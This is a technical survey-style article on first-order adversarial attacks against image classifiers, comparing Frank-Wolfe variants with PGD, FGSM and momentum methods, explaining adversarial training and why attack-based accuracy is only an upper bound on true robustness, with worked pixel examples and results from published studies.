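# How strong Frank-Wolfe and other first-order attacks are against adversarially trained classifiers

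## What an attack optimises and what adversarial training changes

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. The alteration can be too small for a person to notice. Attacks are algorithms that search for such alterations, and defences are ways of building models that resist them. One of the few defences to have held up is adversarial training, in which a model learns from images that an attack has perturbed.

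Attacks are also the usual way to measure a defence. Researchers run an attack on a set of test images and count how many the model still classifies correctly. If the attack is weak, the count overstates the model's robustness. Most common attacks are first-order, meaning that they search using only the gradients of a loss. The best known is projected gradient descent (PGD), which steps along the gradient and then moves the result back inside the permitted limits. The Frank-Wolfe method is an alternative that never leaves those limits, so it doesn't need to move back. Both easily defeat ordinary classifiers, but that is little evidence of how well they work against a model trained to resist them.

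### The attack as an optimisation problem

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x, a list of d numbers, and returns one score for each class. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, d is 32 × 32 pixels times three colours, or 3,072 values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The scores are the logits, written z_1, z_2 and so on, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. The cross-entropy loss compares the logits with the true label y:

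CE = log(1 + sum over i ≠ y of exp(z_i − z_y))

The cross-entropy loss is close to zero when the true class's logit is much higher than the others, and it grows as the gap shrinks. For example, if three classes have logits 4, 2 and 1 and the first is the true class, the loss is 0.17. If a change to the image turns the logits into 2.5, 3 and 1, the loss rises to 1.05 and the prediction changes to the second class.

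Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights to lower this loss. An attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, set the problem out in what is now the usual way. With δ for the perturbation added to the image, it reads:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

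The first constraint limits the perturbation δ to a budget ε, and the second keeps the result a valid image, since a pixel that is already pure white cannot get any brighter. The norm determines how the size of δ is measured. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the usual choice for CIFAR-10, allows every colour value to change by up to 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. An ℓ1 budget tends to produce sparse perturbations, with large changes to a few values and none to the rest.

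Budgets in different norms are not interchangeable. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (Tsiligkaridis and Roberts, 2020) points out that the longest perturbation allowed by an ℓ∞ budget of ε in d dimensions has ℓ2 length ε√d. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, this length is 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The same perturbation has an ℓ1 length of 96.4.

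The attacker wants a wrong prediction and maximises cross-entropy as a stand-in. A high cross-entropy usually leads to a wrong prediction, but in the three-class example the prediction can still be correct at a loss of 1.05 if the two wrong classes split the remaining probability evenly. An attack can therefore raise the loss considerably without causing a misclassification, which is one reason the choice of loss affects an attack's strength.

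*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes fixed-budget attacks, which look for the greatest error within a given ε, from minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. PGD and Frank-Wolfe are normally fixed-budget attacks.

A threat model specifies the norm, the budget and the attacker's access to the model. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) defines a white-box attack as one with access to both the model's outputs and its gradients. A black-box attacker has no access to gradients, and either queries the model for its scores or prepares adversarial examples on another model, hoping they transfer. Robustness research mostly assumes white-box access because it aims to measure worst-case performance, and a defence that depends on secrecy could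 make a model look more robust than it is.

### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts the attack problem inside the training problem. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work has kept, with θ for the model's weights:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of { maximum over allowed δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) }

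In practice, adversarial training alternates between the inner maximisation, which is the attack, and the outer minimisation, which trains the network. For each batch of images, a few steps of PGD produce copies perturbed to raise the loss under the current weights, and an ordinary training step then lowers the loss on those copies. Each attack step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so the procedure is several times slower than standard training.

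Because the inner problem is not concave, a gradient method can get stuck in poor solutions. To test whether this happens to PGD, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. The final losses were also far smaller on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones. From these results, they conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would find much better solutions than PGD.

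If the conjecture holds, a Frank-Wolfe attack may match a well-run PGD attack on a robust model but should not beat it by much. Later measurements on the original CIFAR-10 model fit the conjecture fairly well, with stronger attacks lowering its published accuracy under attack, 47.04%, by only three percentage points. In 2020, Croce and Hein reduced it to 44.75% with a version of PGD that sets its own step size, and to 44.04% with AutoAttack, their fixed ensemble of four attacks.

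The robustness gained from adversarial training comes from the perturbed images. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) isolate this effect in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. They trained "student" networks on CIFAR-10 to reproduce the outputs that a PGD-trained "teacher" gave on clean images. The teacher kept 42.48% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A student that saw only clean images reached 81.32% accuracy on clean data and 0.52% under attack. A student trained on perturbed images with the same targets reached 77.08% on clean data and 41.64% under attack.

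Adversarial training also needs a strong enough attack. PGD may miss the worst perturbation, so the loss it reaches is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and training reduces that bound rather than the worst-case loss itself. The gap between the two can be very large with a one-step attack. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts describe models that become highly robust to the single-step attack they trained on, while stronger multi-step attacks still fool them completely.

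### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

If an attack finds a perturbation within the budget that changes the model's prediction for an image, the result is conclusive, because anyone can run the model on the altered image and see the error. If the attack fails, such a perturbation may not exist, or the search may have missed it. Accuracy under attack counts the image as robust in both cases, so it can overstate but never understate the true robust accuracy, which is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation.

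*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "obscurity" for the gap between a model's true worst-case loss and the loss a particular attack reaches. This gap can be very large. PixelDefend, a defence from 2017, kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in its original evaluation, but its accuracy fell below 10% when Uesato and colleagues used an attack that estimates its search direction from the model's outputs, without gradients. For an adversarially trained model that started from 47%, they could only say that accuracy was "below 47%".

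Computing the true figure exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note, so for most models it stays unknown. It can be approached from below as well. A verifier is a program that tries to prove, for a given image, that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction, and certified accuracy is the share of images for which it succeeds. A proof of this kind holds against every attack, including those nobody has invented yet. The three quantities always stand in this order:

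certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 test images right. An attack breaks 35 of those 90, and a verifier proves 40 of the remaining 55 safe. The other 15 are unresolved, so the true robust accuracy is between 40% and 55%. If a second attack breaks 6 of the 15, the upper bound drops to 49%, even though the model has not changed.

The middle term can be computed for small networks. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) computes it for classifiers of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by finding either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists for every test image. The table shows accuracies, converted from the paper's error rates, for one small convolutional architecture trained for provable robustness at four ℓ∞ budgets.

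| ℓ∞ budget | Earlier certificate | True robust accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.18% | 95.62% | 95.89% |
| 0.2 | 82.50% | 89.32% | 90.46% |
| 0.3 | 64.97% | 74.21% | 77.30% |
| 0.4 | 37.51% | 51.02% | 60.78% |

PGD missed about one image in 400 at the smallest budget and almost one in ten at the largest. These networks are tiny and were trained in a special way, so the sizes of the gaps do not carry over to modern models, but the results do show that a respectable first-order attack can miss many adversarial examples.

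The lower bound can be just as loose. In 2026 Melis and colleagues compared an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with one trained for verification, both at 8/255. The network trained for verification had 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack and 35.84% certified accuracy, a gap of less than one point. The adversarially trained network had a higher accuracy under attack, 41.99%, but its certified accuracy was approximately zero because the verifier had not proved any of the first ten images safe within a limit of 1,000 seconds. The lack of proof is not evidence that the network is vulnerable. For adversarially trained models of useful size, the upper bound is often the only informative number, and how tight it is depends on the attack. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues still list this among the unsolved problems of standard evaluation, since a high robust accuracy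 alone does not show whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak.

The bound makes it simple to compare two attacks on the same model, images and threat model. Both figures are at or above the true value, so the lower one is closer to it, and we can tell which attack did better without knowing that value.

### Where attacks can be told apart

That comparison needs a model on which the attacks differ. The model collection of RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, contains a convenient pair. Both are WideResNet-28-10 networks, a common design for CIFAR-10, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues list both at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 under AutoAttack. The standard model falls from 94.78% accuracy on clean images to 0.00%. The adversarially trained model, which Carmon and colleagues published in 2019, falls from 89.69% to 59.53%. It gives up five points on clean images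 and keeps nearly 6,000 of the 10,000 test images under an attack that leaves the standard model with none. (The best entry in the same collection, from 2024, stands at 73.71%.)

Attack success has saturated on the standard model. Two methods of quite different quality can both score 100%, because the better one has no more images to break. Testing on such a model can still reveal a very poor attack. Korotkova and Katrutsa found that the single-step fast gradient sign method, with the same budget of 8/255, left an undefended ResNet-56 with 50.72% accuracy. But the test cannot separate a good multi-step attack from a better one, so a success rate near 100% on undefended classifiers is weak evidence of an attack's strength.

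The attacks do differ in strength on the Carmon model. In 2020 Croce and Hein ran the four members of AutoAttack on it separately. Square Attack, a random search without gradients, left 66.63% accuracy. Self-tuning PGD on the cross-entropy loss left 61.74%, a minimum-norm attack called FAB left 60.12%, and self-tuning PGD with a different loss, aimed at particular wrong classes, left 59.54%. The weakest and strongest attacks differ by about 700 images. The whole ensemble fooled the model on only one more image than its best member did. The model's original evaluation had reported 62.5% accuracy, about three points more than the ensemble left on the same network.

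The ranking of attacks can differ from one robust model to another. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, at a budget of 0.3, Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks, reducing accuracy to 88.56%, compared with 90.57% for either form of PGD. On their CIFAR-10 model, it was the weakest by more than eight percentage points. A claim that one attack is stronger than another therefore needs evidence from several robust models, preferably on more than one dataset.

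Saturation also depends on the budget. Korotkova and Katrutsa's ℓ1 attacks on the undefended ResNet-56 had a budget of at most 64/255, enough to move one colour value by 64 steps or all 3,072 of them by about a fiftieth of a step each. The network's accuracy started at 94.37%, and none of these attacks brought it below 92%. An undefended model can look robust if the budget is small enough. At budgets between this extreme and those at which every attack succeeds, attacks differ measurably even on a standard model. Scionis and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against ε over the whole range instead of reporting it at one point. Minimum-norm attacks yield such a curve directly because they return a distance for each image, and those distances can differ between two attacks even when both succeed on every image.

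## How projected-gradient and Frank-Wolfe attacks work

The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written g below, has one entry for each colour value. The sign of an entry shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss. One forward and one backward pass through the network produce all the entries. The attacks in this section differ in how they turn g into a step and how they keep the perturbation δ within the budget.

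### From one gradient step to PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses a single gradient. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived it by replacing the loss with its linear approximation around the original image:

L(f(x + δ), y) ≈ L(f(x), y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

Under an ℓ∞ budget, each δᵢ can take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the others do. The sum is therefore largest when every δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ:

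δ = ε · sign(g)

The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, so it can grow with the number of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same reasoning to explain why tiny changes can have large effects. If a linear unit has d weights with average absolute value m, this perturbation shifts its output by εmd, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly, because the loss depends on the image only through one linear function. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

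A deep network is only roughly linear within the budget, so the gradient at the original image can be a poor guide to the loss further away. Mądry and colleagues observed adversarial perturbations whose inner product with that gradient was negative. FGSM can't find these, because its perturbation has a positive inner product with the gradient unless the gradient is zero.

Iterative FGSM takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. PGD, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, also starts from a random point within the budget and applies a projection after every step:

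δ ← P(δ + α · sign(g))

Here α is the step size, and the projection P replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ budget, P clips the change in each colour value. If the budget is 8/255 and a step brings the change to 11/255, the projection sets it to 8/255. A second clip keeps the altered image's colour values between 0 and 1.

An attack needs no projection if it starts at the original image and takes T steps of size ε/T. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) mentions this step size as an alternative to clipping. However, with steps this small, a pixel reaches the limit of the budget only if its gradient sign never changes. With larger steps and clipping, a pixel can reach one limit and still move to the opposite one. APGD, the self-tuning version of PGD, adjusts the step size α during the run.

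Textbook projected gradient descent steps along the gradient g itself. According to *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025), FGSM and its iterative form differ from an ordinary gradient step only in using the sign function. *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) gives a practical reason for using the sign. Gradients near a correctly classified image are small, so raw gradient steps need a very large step size to move at all. That step size soon carries the attack outside the allowed set, and the projection then leaves it almost stationary at the boundary.

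A sign step moves each pixel by α, however small the gradient, unless the gradient at that pixel is exactly zero. It gives the largest increase in the linear approximation of the loss among steps that change no pixel by more than α. For an ℓ2 budget, the matching step of length α is α · g/‖g‖₂. The projection then shortens δ to length ε if it is longer.

Momentum replaces the current gradient with a decaying sum of all the gradients so far. Dong and colleagues introduced the version known as MI-FGSM, with μ for the decay factor:

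m ← μ · m + g/‖g‖₁

δ ← δ + (ε/T) · sign(m)

The method reduces to iterative FGSM when μ = 0. Dong and colleagues divide each gradient by its ℓ1 norm because gradients vary widely in scale between iterations, and one large gradient could otherwise dominate the sum. If a pixel's gradient keeps switching sign, its contributions partly cancel, which makes the update direction steadier.

MI-FGSM adds momentum to iterative FGSM to produce perturbations that transfer to other models. Both attacks fooled Inception v3, a classifier for the ImageNet photograph collection, on every image. The same perturbations fooled a second network, Inception v4, on 22.8% of images with iterative FGSM and 48.8% with MI-FGSM.

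### The Frank-Wolfe step

PGD steps first and corrects afterwards. The Frank-Wolfe method, which Frank and Wolfe published in 1956 for constrained convex problems, picks a target inside the allowed set and moves part of the way towards it. The target is the allowed point v at which the linear approximation of the loss is highest:

v = the point with ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ε that maximises ⟨g, v⟩

where ⟨g, v⟩ is the inner product g₁v₁ + … + g_dv_d. The routine that finds v is the linear minimisation oracle (LMO). The name comes from the usual convention of minimising, under which v has the opposite sign. The attack then mixes v into the current perturbation with a weight γ between 0 and 1:

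δ ← (1 − γ)δ + γv

The new δ lies on the line segment between two allowed points. The set of perturbations within a norm budget is convex, meaning it contains the segment between any two of its points, so the new δ stays within the budget.

The LMO is useful only if it takes little compute. It has a closed form for each of the three common norms. Korotkova and Katrutsa tabulate these forms, and Chen and colleagues derive the general ℓp case from Hölder's inequality. The table lists the formulas in the maximising convention, the results for four pixels with gradient g = (0.3, 0.2, −0.4, 0.1), and the projection that PGD would need instead.

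| Budget | LMO solution v | v in the example | Projection in PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ε · sign(g) | ε(1, 1, −1, 1) | Clip each value to between −ε and ε |
| ℓ2 | ε · g/‖g‖₂ | ε(0.55, 0.37, −0.73, 0.18) | Shorten δ to length ε if it is longer |
| ℓ1 | ±ε at the largest gradient entry, with that entry's sign, and 0 elsewhere | ε(0, 0, −1, 0) | No simple formula; needs a special algorithm |

Under an ℓ1 budget, the LMO puts the whole budget on a single colour value. An attack that starts from the original image therefore changes at most K values in K steps.

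Under an ℓ∞ budget, v is exactly the FGSM perturbation. If the attack starts from δ = 0 and takes a full step with γ = 1, the update becomes

δ ← (1 − 1) · 0 + 1 · ε · sign(g) = ε · sign(g)

so one full Frank-Wolfe step is FGSM. This is also what happens on the first iteration of the usual step rule, γ = 2/(k + 2), where k counts iterations from zero. The rule gives step sizes of 1, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on. Because the first step has γ = 1, it erases the starting point completely. A random start still affects the outcome, but only by changing where the attack computes its first gradient.

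Tsiligkaridis and Roberts use the more general rule c/(c + k) with c above 1. They also show that the perturbation after K steps is a weighted average of all the points the LMO has returned, with weights that never decrease from one step to the next. For the rule 2/(k + 2), the point from iteration k has weight 2(k + 1)/(K(K + 1)). After ten steps, the first point has a weight of 1.8% and the last has 18%. Under ℓ∞, each pixel's final change is ε times the weighted average of the signs (+1 or −1) that the LMO returned for it, so a pixel reaches the limit of the budget only if its gradient kept the same sign at every step.

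Averaging could weaken the attack if the gradients point towards different maxima at different steps. Mądry and colleagues measured the loss on straight lines between pairs of maxima that PGD had found. The loss was highest at the ends and clearly lower in the middle, although still well above the loss at a random point. A Frank-Wolfe perturbation that mixes corners belonging to different maxima may end up in such a dip, at least until the later corners outweigh the earlier ones.

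The step rule doesn't depend on the loss, so the loss can fall from one iteration to the next. *Conditional Gradient Methods* (Braun, Carderera and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the Frank-Wolfe family, shows how the rule can overshoot when minimising x² on the interval from −1 to 1. Starting at 1, the rule 2/(k + 2) gives −1, 1/3, −1/3, 1/5 and −1/5, passing the minimum every time. A line search, which tries different step sizes and takes the best, reaches zero in one step, but in an attack each step size it tries requires another forward pass. Keeping the best perturbation found so far, instead of returning the last one, is a precaution that takes less computation.

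The ℓ∞ update can also be written in a form that is easier to compare with PGD:

δ ← δ + γε · sign(g) − γδ

The first two terms are a sign step of size γε, just as in PGD. The last term shrinks the perturbation by a fraction γ, which keeps it within the ε limit, as clipping does in PGD. Chen and colleagues regard this shrinking as the method's main advantage, because pulling the image back towards the original should produce smaller perturbations.

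Their attack adds momentum to the basic method. They wrote it for targeted attacks, which minimise the loss for a chosen wrong class. In the untargeted form, with β for the momentum factor, it reads:

```
δ ← 0
m ← gradient of the loss at x
for k = 0, 1, …, T − 1:
    g ← gradient of the loss at x + δ
    m ← β·m + (1 − β)·g
    v ← point with ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ε that maximises ⟨m, v⟩
    δ ← (1 − γₖ)·δ + γₖ·v
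    δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
return x + δ
```

Unlike MI-FGSM, this version averages the gradients without rescaling them first. If the gradients grow during the attack, as they often do when the classifier starts out very confident, the later ones dominate the average.

The clip at the end of the loop projects onto the range of valid pixel values, so the method is projection-free only with respect to the norm budget. Under ℓ∞ the clip is avoidable, because the budget and the pixel range together restrict each colour value to an interval, and the LMO can return the upper or lower end of it. An ℓ1 budget combined with the pixel range has no such simple solution.

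### Four pixels by hand

Suppose an image has four pixels, none of them close to black or white, and the attack has an ℓ∞ budget of ε. At the original image the gradient is (0.3, 0.2, −0.4, 0.1), with signs (+, +, −, +). Both Frank-Wolfe with γ = 1 and sign-PGD with a step of ε, started from the original image, move to the same corner of the allowed set:

δ = ε(1, 1, −1, 1)

At this corner the gradient is (0.3, −0.1, −0.4, 0.1). The second pixel's sign has flipped, so the first step pushed that pixel too far or in the wrong direction. The LMO now returns v = ε(1, −1, −1, 1), and Frank-Wolfe takes its second step with γ = 2/3:

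δ = (1/3) · ε(1, 1, −1, 1) + (2/3) · ε(1, −1, −1, 1) = ε(1, −1/3, −1, 1)

Sign-PGD adds a full step to the current perturbation and clips the result:

δ = clip(ε(1, 1, −1, 1) + ε(1, −1, −1, 1)) = clip(ε(2, 0, −2, 2)) = ε(1, 0, −1, 1)

Both attacks give the same values for the three pixels whose signs did not change. Frank-Wolfe has moved the second pixel below its original value, while PGD has returned it to that value. If the sign stays negative for a third step, Frank-Wolfe moves the pixel to −2ε/3 and PGD moves it to −ε, the limit of the budget in that direction. Frank-Wolfe can only approach this limit because its average always retains some of the first corner.

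The PGD result depends strongly on the step size. With a step of ε/4 and the same gradient signs, two steps give ε(1/2, 0, −1/2, 1/2), which uses only half the budget on three of the pixels. Any comparison of Frank-Wolfe with PGD is therefore specific to the PGD step size used.

Momentum would change the second Frank-Wolfe step. With β = 0.5, the averaged gradient for the second pixel is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = 0.05, which is still positive, so the LMO returns the first corner again and the perturbation does not move. If the pixel's gradient stays at −0.1, the average becomes negative on the third step, one iteration later than without momentum. This delay helps if the sign change was temporary, but otherwise it wastes a gradient computation.

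### Away steps and pairwise steps

Ordinary Frank-Wolfe can reduce the weight of an early corner only gradually. Away-step and pairwise Frank-Wolfe remove this limitation by recording which points make up the current perturbation. They store it as a weighted average of points that the LMO has returned, called atoms, together with their weights. The atoms with positive weight form the active set. After two steps in the four-pixel example, the active set contains

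- a = ε(1, 1, −1, 1), with weight 1/3
- b = ε(1, −1, −1, 1), with weight 2/3

On each iteration, away-step Frank-Wolfe finds the best target v in the whole allowed set and the worst atom w in the active set, the one with the smallest inner product with the gradient. It then moves either towards v or directly away from w, whichever makes the linear approximation rise faster. Moving away from w reduces its weight and scales up all the others. The algorithm limits the step so that the weight of w cannot become negative. If the step reaches this limit, w drops out of the active set.

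Suppose the third gradient in the example has the same signs as the second. The best target is b and the worst atom is a. Moving towards b would change only the second pixel, by at most 2ε/3, whereas the direction away from a changes it by 4ε/3 per unit of γ, so the algorithm prefers the away step. The largest step it can take is the weight of a divided by the remaining weight, (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2. If it takes this full step, the result is

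δ = ε(1, −1/3, −1, 1) + (1/2) · ε(0, −4/3, 0, 0) = ε(1, −1, −1, 1)

so a has disappeared and the perturbation is exactly b. Pairwise Frank-Wolfe gets there by transferring weight directly from the worst atom to the best target, in this case the whole 1/3 from a to b, and leaves any other atoms alone. Ordinary Frank-Wolfe would have stopped at −2ε/3 for the second pixel.

These variants have much better convergence guarantees than the basic method when the objective is smooth and strongly convex and the allowed set is a polytope, a region with flat sides and corners. Braun and colleagues give an error bound for the away-step variant that shrinks by a constant factor at least every second iteration. The ℓ∞ and ℓ1 budgets define polytopes, but the ℓ2 budget does not, and a deep network's loss is not strongly convex under any of them. Even if it were, the corresponding bound for the pairwise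 variant would be useless because it contains the factorial of the number of corners. An ℓ1 budget on a CIFAR-10 image has 6,144 corners, and an ℓ∞ budget has 2 to the power of 3,072.

The active set also makes the variants hard to run in batches. A graphics processor is fast because it applies the same operation to hundreds of images at once. In away-step Frank-Wolfe, one image may need a step towards a new target while another needs a step away from an old atom, each with its own maximum step size. Atoms also drop out at different times, so the active sets differ in size. Under ℓ∞, each new atom takes as much memory as a whole image, and finding the worst atom means searching the whole active set.

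Korotkova and Katrutsa call the away-step method "not batch-friendly" and ran it one image at a time. For ten ℓ1 steps on the undefended ResNet-56, they report 3.9 seconds per image, compared with 13 milliseconds for ordinary Frank-Wolfe. The two attacks left almost the same accuracy, so the away-step method had no real advantage on that network. The 300-fold difference in running time overstates the difference in computation, because processing one image at a time left most of the processor idle.

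### What the convergence guarantee covers

The usual measure of progress for these methods is the Frank-Wolfe gap:

G(δ) = the maximum of ⟨g, v − δ⟩ over all v with ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ε

G(δ) is the largest further rise in the loss that the linear approximation at δ predicts within the budget. It is never negative, because choosing v = δ gives zero. In the basic method the LMO has already found the maximising v, so computing the gap takes almost no extra work. At the first corner of the four-pixel example, with the new gradient (0.3, −0.1, −0.4, 0.1), three pixels already have the values that maximise the linear approximation, so they contribute zero. The second pixel is 2ε away from its maximising value, so the gap is 2ε × 0.1 = 0.2ε. A point with zero gap is stationary, meaning that no small move within the budget raises the loss to first order.

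Chen and colleagues prove that their momentum attack finds a point with a small gap. Their bound rests on two assumptions:

- The loss is smooth. Between any two images, its gradient changes by at most a constant M times the ℓ2 distance between them.
- The allowed set is bounded, with an ℓ2 diameter of D.

Let H be the difference between the highest loss in the allowed set and the loss at the start. With a suitable constant step size, the smallest gap among the T iterates satisfies

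smallest G ≤ √(2CMD²H/T), where C = (3 − β)/(1 − β)

The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many steps. Momentum with β = 0.9 raises C from 3 to 21, which loosens the bound by a factor of about 2.6, so the case for momentum rests on experiments.

The boundedness assumption always holds under a norm budget. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, D is 3.48. The smoothness assumption is more doubtful because many networks use units that output zero for every negative input, and the gradient jumps where such a unit switches on. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails for general networks, but defend it by citing evidence that batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal values, makes the loss considerably smoother. That makes the assumption a better approximation, but the theorem still does not strictly apply.

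The step sizes also don't match. The constant step in the theorem depends on M and H, which are unknown for a real network. For the method without momentum, Braun and colleagues give bounds with the same 1/√T rate for line search and for a rule based on M, and note that a step of 1/√(k + 1) does similarly well. None of these results covers the rule 2/(k + 2) on a non-convex problem. That rule's well-known guarantee, that the error shrinks like 1/k, is for smooth convex minimisation.

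Even if every assumption held, the theorem would give only a nearly stationary point. Braun and colleagues point out that on non-convex problems a zero gap is necessary for a local optimum but does not establish one. A single pixel is enough to show what can go wrong. Let δ range from −1 to 1, let the loss be

0.1 − 0.2δ + δ² + 0.4δ³

and suppose the classifier makes a mistake only when the loss exceeds 1. At δ = 0 the loss is 0.1 and its slope is −0.2, so FGSM, Frank-Wolfe and sign-PGD all move towards δ = −1. There the loss is 0.9, the slope still points out of the allowed set and the gap is zero. The attacks stop, and the classifier is still correct. At δ = 1 the loss is 1.3 and the classifier is wrong. Any attack that happened to start above 0.1 would have found this, which is why random restarts are useful.

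A small gap is not evidence that an attack has come near the worst perturbation, because the gap can also be small before the first step. At the original image under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the gap equals ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. It is therefore close to zero when the gradient there is close to zero, as can happen when a classifier is extremely confident.

### What an iteration costs

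Frank-Wolfe needs the same forward and backward pass per iteration as PGD, and Tsiligkaridis and Roberts note that the number of these passes largely determines how much compute adversarial training with PGD takes. Frank-Wolfe avoids PGD's projection, but under an ℓ∞ budget that projection is a clip, which takes a few operations on each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. By comparison, even the small ResNet-56 has 860,000 parameters and applies most of them at many positions in the image. Skipping the clip therefore saves almost no time, and an ℓ2 projection takes only slightly more computation. Frank-Wolfe can be faster than PGD under these budgets only if it needs fewer iterations.

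Avoiding the projection matters more for other constraints. For ℓp budgets with p other than 1, 2 and ∞, Braun and colleagues report that the LMO takes time proportional to the number of values, while the projection needs an iterative algorithm that takes longer when more accuracy is required. For an ℓ1 budget, the projection is harder than clipping, but it can still take little time compared with the gradient. Korotkova and Katrutsa timed five-step ℓ1 attacks on a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. Frank-Wolfe took 1.94 seconds per image, 7% less than PGD's 2.09 seconds.

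In the reported timings on ResNet-56, one Frank-Wolfe step took 1.3 milliseconds per image, compared with 162 for PGD. The projection cannot explain most of that difference, because FGSM took 154 milliseconds on the same network, even though it needs one gradient and no ℓ1 projection, essentially the same work as one Frank-Wolfe step. The most likely cause is a difference in how the attacks were run, such as how many images the processor handled at once. Counting gradient passes avoids this problem and is a fairer way to compare the attacks' computation than running time.

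## What Frank-Wolfe attacks achieve on undefended classifiers

Two studies directly compare Frank-Wolfe with PGD on undefended classifiers, and both report an advantage for Frank-Wolfe. Chen and colleagues, in a paper published in 2020, tested their momentum version under ℓ∞ budgets. Both attacks succeeded on every image, but Frank-Wolfe needed fewer iterations and smaller perturbations. Korotkova and Katrutsa tested several Frank-Wolfe variants under ℓ1 budgets in December 2025 and found that Frank-Wolfe reduced the classifiers' accuracy more than PGD did.

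### Targeted ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST and ImageNet

Chen and colleagues ran targeted attacks and picked the target class at random for each image. For MNIST, they attacked a six-layer convolutional network on 1,000 images it classified correctly, with a budget of 0.3. For ImageNet, they attacked Inception v3 on 250 images, with a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. Distortion in the table is the average ℓ∞ size of the perturbation.

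| Attack | MNIST success | Iterations | Distortion | ImageNet success | Iterations | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 21.5% | 1 | 0.300 | 1.2% | 1 | 0.050 |
| PGD | 100% | 6.2 | 0.277 | 100% | 8.7 | 0.049 |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 4.0 | 0.279 | 100% | 5.0 | 0.049 |
| Frank-Wolfe with momentum | 100% | 3.3 | 0.256 | 100% | 4.8 | 0.019 |

The success rates separate FGSM from the multi-step attacks but can't rank the other three.

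Frank-Wolfe needed about half as many iterations as PGD on both datasets. Much of that gain probably comes from momentum, which the PGD baseline lacked. MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to sign steps, is a closer comparison. On ImageNet, PGD averaged 8.7 iterations, MI-FGSM 5.0 and Frank-Wolfe 4.8. On MNIST, the averages were 6.2, 4.0 and 3.3. The paper gives no error bars, and the ImageNet difference of 0.2 iterations over 250 images is weak evidence that Frank-Wolfe is faster than MI-FGSM.

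The distortion result on ImageNet is more striking, since Frank-Wolfe used less than half the budget. The step sizes explain a good part of it. According to the appendix, Chen and colleagues used a constant weight of γ = 0.1 there. An attack that starts at the original image and always moves a tenth of the way towards a corner has changed each pixel by at most

ε(1 − 0.9ᵏ)

after k steps. For k = 4.8 and ε = 0.05 this is 0.020, and the reported average is 0.019. The attack stopped when it succeeded, and by then it could not have gone much further. It would have needed 22 steps to reach 90% of the budget. PGD used a step of 0.03, so two steps in the same direction were enough to reach the limit.

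On MNIST, Frank-Wolfe's distortion was only 8% below PGD's. Frank-Wolfe used γ = 0.5 there, which made its first step 0.15, larger than PGD's step of 0.1. Its distortion was therefore much lower than PGD's only where Frank-Wolfe took small steps.

The two methods also had different step sizes available. Chen and colleagues tuned every attack by grid search, but the smallest PGD step they tried on ImageNet was 0.01, twice the size of Frank-Wolfe's first step. PGD with a step of 0.005 might have produced similarly small perturbations. But a step of 0.01 covers a distance of 0.02 in two iterations, and the grid search still selected 0.03, so step size may not be the whole explanation. The paper doesn't report the results at other step sizes or the criterion for choosing among them.

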